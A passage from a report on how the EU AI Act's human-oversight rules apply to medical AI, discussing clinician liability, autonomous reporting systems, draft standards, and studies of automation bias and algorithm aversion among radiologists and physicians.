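Articles 13 and 14 place duties on the manufacturer and Article 26 on the deployer, so an employed doctor who accepts a wrong output breaches none of them. A radiologist who uses AI in their own practice is a deployer, but an employed one normally works under the hospital's authority. Kotter and colleagues appear to disagree, since they write that "any radiologist or imaging department" using AI in clinical practice is a deployer, but the examples they give with their definitions are a hospital, a clinic and a radiology practice.

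Clinicians still have duties under other laws and professional rules. Ungureanu, Matei and Malita (2025) review liability, with a focus on Romania, in *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*. They conclude that a radiologist who approves an erroneous AI recommendation without verifying it is responsible for the error. A clinician can therefore be liable for an oversight failure that began with a confusing interface or an understaffed department.

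The European Society of Radiology wants regulations to define the professional role of the person who oversees each type of AI application. It says this person should generally have adequate training for the task that the AI performs, so software that interprets images may need a radiologist. The society also requests model cards that list the age, gender, ethnicity and other illnesses of the patients in the training data. These would help a radiologist judge whether the patient being examined resembles those patients.

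Training alone may not be enough, because radiologists' workloads are already heavy. The society therefore asks for research on mental load to find out how much a person can oversee effectively. It also recommends regular training and recertification, with and without AI, so that radiologists keep the skills they need when a system fails.

### Must a clinician review every output?

The only rule in Article 14 that requires people to verify individual outputs is paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification systems. Deployers of these systems may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions. The legislators evidently could have written a similar duty for medical devices, but they did not. Paragraph 3 also makes oversight depend on a system's level of autonomy, which suggests that systems with a good deal of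 autonomy can comply.

The best textual argument for the other side is that paragraph 4 requires overseers to be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation", which they can't do if they never see the output. But the paragraph requires this ability, like the others it lists, only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Ungureanu and colleagues take a stricter view, writing that the AI Act does not allow autonomous medical AI and that people must supervise these systems permanently, including by verifying and correcting their results. Article 14 does not mention permanent supervision, and their account is not quite consistent, because they also write that radiologists must oversee every level of automation except the highest. They add that nobody has yet used fully autonomous systems in radiology. But the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark in 2022 for ChestLink,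 which reports chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that they are normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. The certificate predates the AI Act, so it shows that device law can permit autonomous reporting, but not how authorities will read Article 14.

Shojaei and colleagues discuss a similar example, a class III system that analyses MRI scans and clinical data for signs of clinically significant prostate cancer. If the system rules out such cancer with high confidence, its output is the final diagnosis and no radiologist reads the scan. Radiologists read the scans that the system assesses with less confidence or flags as possible cancer. Users can override the system and send any scan to a radiologist, for example because the image is poor or the output does not seem to match it, and they should record the reason.

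Shojaei and colleagues note that a duty to review every scan would defeat the purpose of such a system, and cite a study in which AI triage of prostate MRI reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%. They consider routine review unnecessary if safeguards are in place and the system has a proven ability to rule out cancer, particularly if it does so about as reliably as expert radiologists. Their legal analysis is based on a hypothetical case, so it cannot show whether a real system would perform well enough.

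Scans that the system clears are difficult to oversee because the MRI operator may be the only person who looks at them before the result becomes final. Operators can recognise a blurred image but are not usually trained to find a tumour. Shojaei and colleagues therefore spread oversight across the department. Operators check image quality, radiologists re-read a random sample of cleared scans, and urologists and pathologists report cancers found later. If several cleared patients turn out to have cancer, the hospital should report a suspected serious incident.

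Re-reading a random sample of scans can reveal that a system has become much worse, but it will miss most of the patients the system wrongly clears, so their safety depends mainly on the system's accuracy. Suppose the system clears 1,000 men in a year, 10 of them wrongly, and radiologists re-read 100 of those scans chosen at random. On average the sample will contain one of the ten missed cancers, and there is a 35% chance that it will contain none.

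Data protection law may prohibit this arrangement even if Article 14 permits it. Khan and Saeed (2026) argue in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that hospitals must also assess oversight under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A final cancer diagnosis made without any doctor's involvement could well be such a decision. Shojaei and colleagues did not analyse data protection law in detail, so a hospital would have to resolve this question before adopting their model.

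### Standards and guidelines

A harmonised standard could settle many of these questions. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a manufacturer that follows it meets the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one draft, prEN 18229-1, according to an entry by ISS, the Serbian standards institute. They have since split it up, and their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that Part 1 covered only logging when it went out for comment in May 2026.

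The draft of Part 3, prEN 18229-3, that the German standards institute published on 7 August deals only with human oversight (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). An ISS (2026) entry from March still described Part 3 as covering transparency too. The draft divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review, and includes a clause on situations in which real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The committee apparently does not equate oversight with checking each output before use, which supports the more permissive reading of Article 14.

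Other clauses cover testing for automation bias and limits on the residual risk when the deployer implements the measures. These could give notified bodies something concrete to check. But the draft is not specific to any sector, so device manufacturers would still have to work out how it applies in a radiology department or an operating theatre.

The public enquiry on DIN's version of the draft standard closed on 7 October 2026. Under an exceptional procedure for AI standards, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, and would then address comments only in the standard's next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). This saves time, but a hospital association that spotted an unworkable clause in the draft might have to wait for the next version to see it changed.

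The Commission is also preparing general guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, as the coordination group noted in 2025. In September 2026, Khan and Saeed still described both the guidance and the standards as evolving. A manufacturer designing a device now for sale after August 2028 therefore has to decide how much oversight to build in before it knows what the final standard will require.

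## How well do clinicians catch AI errors, and can the law improve it?

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into commission and omission errors. A radiologist makes a commission error by accepting the software's wrong mark despite evidence against it, and an omission error by overlooking a cancer because the software did not mark it. Omission errors are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

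Psychologists explain the bias mainly by attention. People who have often seen a system get things right start to pay less attention to it, especially if they are tired, busy or working on a complex task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more when an output is hard to check, and that junior staff and non-specialists accept wrong outputs more often. Time pressure probably makes this worse, though *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) describes the concern as growing but not yet definitive.

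Clinicians also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Making clinicians more suspicious of AI could therefore replace one kind of error with the other.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

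Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

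These figures probably overstate the problem in an ordinary clinic. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, and few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. The experiment also compared correct suggestions only with wrong ones, so it cannot show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without AI.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examined how a commercial AI product affected ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these cases slightly less often when they used the AI.

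The AI's false alarms did much less harm. In the 14 cases that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did so with AI. The AI had also marked the mammogram, but its scores of 35% or less may have reassured the readers. These results warrant some caution because the group was small, everyone read without AI first, and the AI was wrong in nearly half the cases, far more often than in real screening.

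Experience seems to help more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI findings. On scans where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI findings but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable either way.

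In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, showing clinicians explanations of a biased AI model's predictions did not significantly reduce the loss of diagnostic accuracy it caused. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, and 226 of them received explanations with the AI's predictions while 231 did not, as The Hospitalist reported. A standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). The systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Some explanations plainly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled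 by biased AI, despite explanations*.

The same problem arises with language models, whose errors appear in fluent prose. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in mid-2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult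 the AI.

### Results from clinical practice

Experiments with planted errors measure how people respond to bad advice, but not whether using AI leaves patients better or worse off overall, because most of an AI system's advice may be good. The best European evidence on the overall effect comes from breast screening.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each woman's risk, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and the AI group required 44% fewer readings. The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include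 those that radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, so AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure.

In Germany, the PRAIM study followed about 463,000 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, without recalling more women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so differences between the groups of women may explain part of the gain, though the researchers adjusted for known differences. A "safety net" feature warned radiologists when they had judged a mammogram normal but the software found it highly suspicious. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The safety net uses software to check the radiologist, whereas Article 14 is about people overseeing the software.

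Both studies suggest that a well-designed combination of people and AI can work despite automation bias. Neither measured how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, or compared the combination with AI alone, so the benefit could come mostly from accurate software and a sensible division of work, with human oversight contributing little.

Some evidence from outside imaging also suggests that clinicians do not simply copy what AI tells them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers did little better than chance when they tried to distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of physicians who had not. This does not show that the physicians would have noticed a serious error.

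Long-term use of AI may weaken the skills that oversight depends on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps. The study compared only procedures performed without AI, before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But if the doctors did lose skill, staff at a hospital that switches off a faulty system may perform worse than they did before it was introduced.

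Other evidence suggests the opposite, at least for beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better than conventionally trained ones, but the study included only six endoscopists. The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* still describes evidence on the question as scarce.

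### When does human review reduce errors?

Whether review helps depends on how many AI errors clinicians correct and how many correct outputs they overrule. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians overrule 19 of its 950 correct outputs, or 2%. The last row of the table shows a better system, with clinicians still overruling 2% of correct outputs.

| Situation | AI errors left uncorrected | Correct outputs overruled | Total errors |
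|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, 50 errors | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Clinicians catch 80% | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| Clinicians catch 40% | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Better AI with 10 errors, clinicians catch all of them | 0 | About 20 | About 20 |

Clinicians who catch 80% of the AI's errors nearly halve the total number of errors. If they catch 40%, the total is almost as high as with the AI alone, and below 38% their review adds more errors than it removes. With the better AI, clinicians who catch every AI error still leave twice as many errors as the AI alone, because their review introduces new ones.

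The strongest objection to relying on human oversight is that clinicians may not catch AI errors, and there is evidence for it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 US physicians access to a language model. Those with access scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physician-AI teams did not outperform medical AI alone.

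Written cases favour the AI, however, because someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. In a hospital, the clinician may know something that is missing from the software's data, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug. Counting errors also gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary follow-up scan, although a hospital might reasonably accept several extra scans to avoid one missed cancer. A system that is usually better than doctors can still fail badly after a hospital replaces its scanners, so someone needs to monitor it even if nobody checks each result.

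The objection therefore applies more to routine review of every output than to oversight itself. Article 14 does not generally require such review for medical devices. If the device's intended purpose allows it, a hospital could have its clinicians concentrate on cases where the AI's output is uncertain or where they have extra information.

### Can the law require awareness?

Article 14(4)(b) requires manufacturers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier write that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that manufacturers will treat the requirement as merely a duty to warn users. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, manufacturers must assess whether their measures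 make people aware of the bias, and should take measures that make it less likely.

Such a duty would be hard to enforce. Courts can infer states of mind, as they do with criminal intent, but a single decision rarely proves bias. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI also missed might have missed it without the AI. Proof usually requires a series of decisions, and re-enacting them as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only viable method for now. An expert could, for instance, check the time stamps in a system's records for signs that the overseer was not paying attention.

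They also point out that people may disagree about the correct answer, such as what counts as fair in hiring. This is less of a problem for cancer detection, where a biopsy or later scans often show whether cancer was present, than for treatment recommendations on which specialists differ.

More fundamentally, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty concerning automation bias does not match the causes of the bias. The manufacturer controls the interface and the instructions, while the hospital controls workload, staffing and much of the training. Yet only the manufacturer has an explicit duty concerning the bias. They think Article 26 can plausibly be read as giving hospitals a corresponding duty. But a duty limited to awareness would still leave out measures such as a lighter workload, which can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

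The Act may also encourage manufacturers to design systems that make clinicians too sceptical, because it mentions over-reliance but not algorithm aversion. In the example above, if the clinicians who catch 80% of errors became suspicious enough to overrule 40 correct outputs instead of 19, the total would return to 50 errors, the same as without review.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to current research, so that manufacturers, and ideally hospitals, have to keep up with it. They think testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be best, but doubt that legislators would require something so costly for every high-risk system. A checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, would be cheaper. The draft European standard on human oversight already has a clause on testing for automation bias.

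### Are clinicians accountable for what they cannot check?

Omeljančiuk and colleagues object that the Act holds clinicians accountable without giving them corresponding control. During a consultation, a clinician can't see why the system gave a particular answer. The clinician may be able to override it, but doing so takes time and may require additional tests. A hospital that questions staff about every override but never about accepting the system's answer would discourage the independence that Article 14 is meant to protect.

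Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, argue that meaningful supervision of a system requires enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. In their view, clinicians need to be able to compare the system's output with the patient's other findings, but not to reconstruct how the model works internally. They also argue that the law should not demand more checking than is reasonable in the circumstances.

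The Act addresses part of this criticism. Oversight is only one of several safeguards, and Article 26 requires the hospital to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. But employed clinicians can still be liable under national law, and Article 26 does not mention time. "Necessary support" should include enough time, since training and authority are of little use to a radiologist who has 20 seconds for each scan.

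### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Training is the remedy closest to the wording of the Act, but the evidence for it is weak. The trial in Pakistan found automation bias even after 20 hours of training, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduces the bias. Training that includes realistic AI errors, with feedback on which ones the clinician missed, may work better than a general warning, but none of these trials tested this.

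Explanations have produced little benefit so far. Jabbour's experiment is one example, and *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map to explain the predictions raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

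Showing the AI's confidence seems more promising in theory. Dratsch has suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, adds that the stated confidence must match the system's real accuracy and that the system should decline to classify ambiguous cases. These are proposals rather than test results. The commercial system in the British study already displayed a score with each mark, but such a score can't alert anyone to a cancer the software hasn't marked.

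The British researchers suggest adjusting the software to miss fewer cancers, since readers seem better able to dismiss false alarms than to find cancers the software misses. They also warn against adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Lowering the alarm threshold alone usually produces more marks, so manufacturers may need a more accurate model to catch more cancers without adding marks.

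Having clinicians decide before they see the AI's output should protect their independent judgement, but the direct evidence is mixed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared both orders among 70 US physicians using a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's output first and 82% when they decided first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. When physicians decided first, their scores on final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%.

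The trial tested overall performance rather than the ability to catch mistakes, because it did not insert errors. It also found a problem with the usual way of having the physician answer first. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system, and in 48% of sampled cases the AI's list then included all three of their initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore record the clinician's view without showing it to the AI.

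Independent opinions from the clinician and the AI offer no protection when both are wrong in the same way. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians uncritically accept an AI's confirmation of their own mistake in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. PRAIM's safety net supports a narrower version of this approach, in which the software raises an alert only after the radiologist has reached a different conclusion.

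Hospitals can easily monitor how often clinicians override the AI, and a rate near zero may mean that clinicians have stopped checking. But the rate doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. In the earlier example, clinicians who catch 80% of the 50 errors and wrongly overrule 19 correct outputs make 59 overrides and leave 29 errors. Clinicians who catch only 40% and wrongly overrule 39 correct outputs also make 59 overrides, but leave 69 errors, more than the AI alone. To distinguish the two groups, the hospital has to compare a sample of both accepted and overridden outputs with biopsies, later scans or an independent expert's reading.
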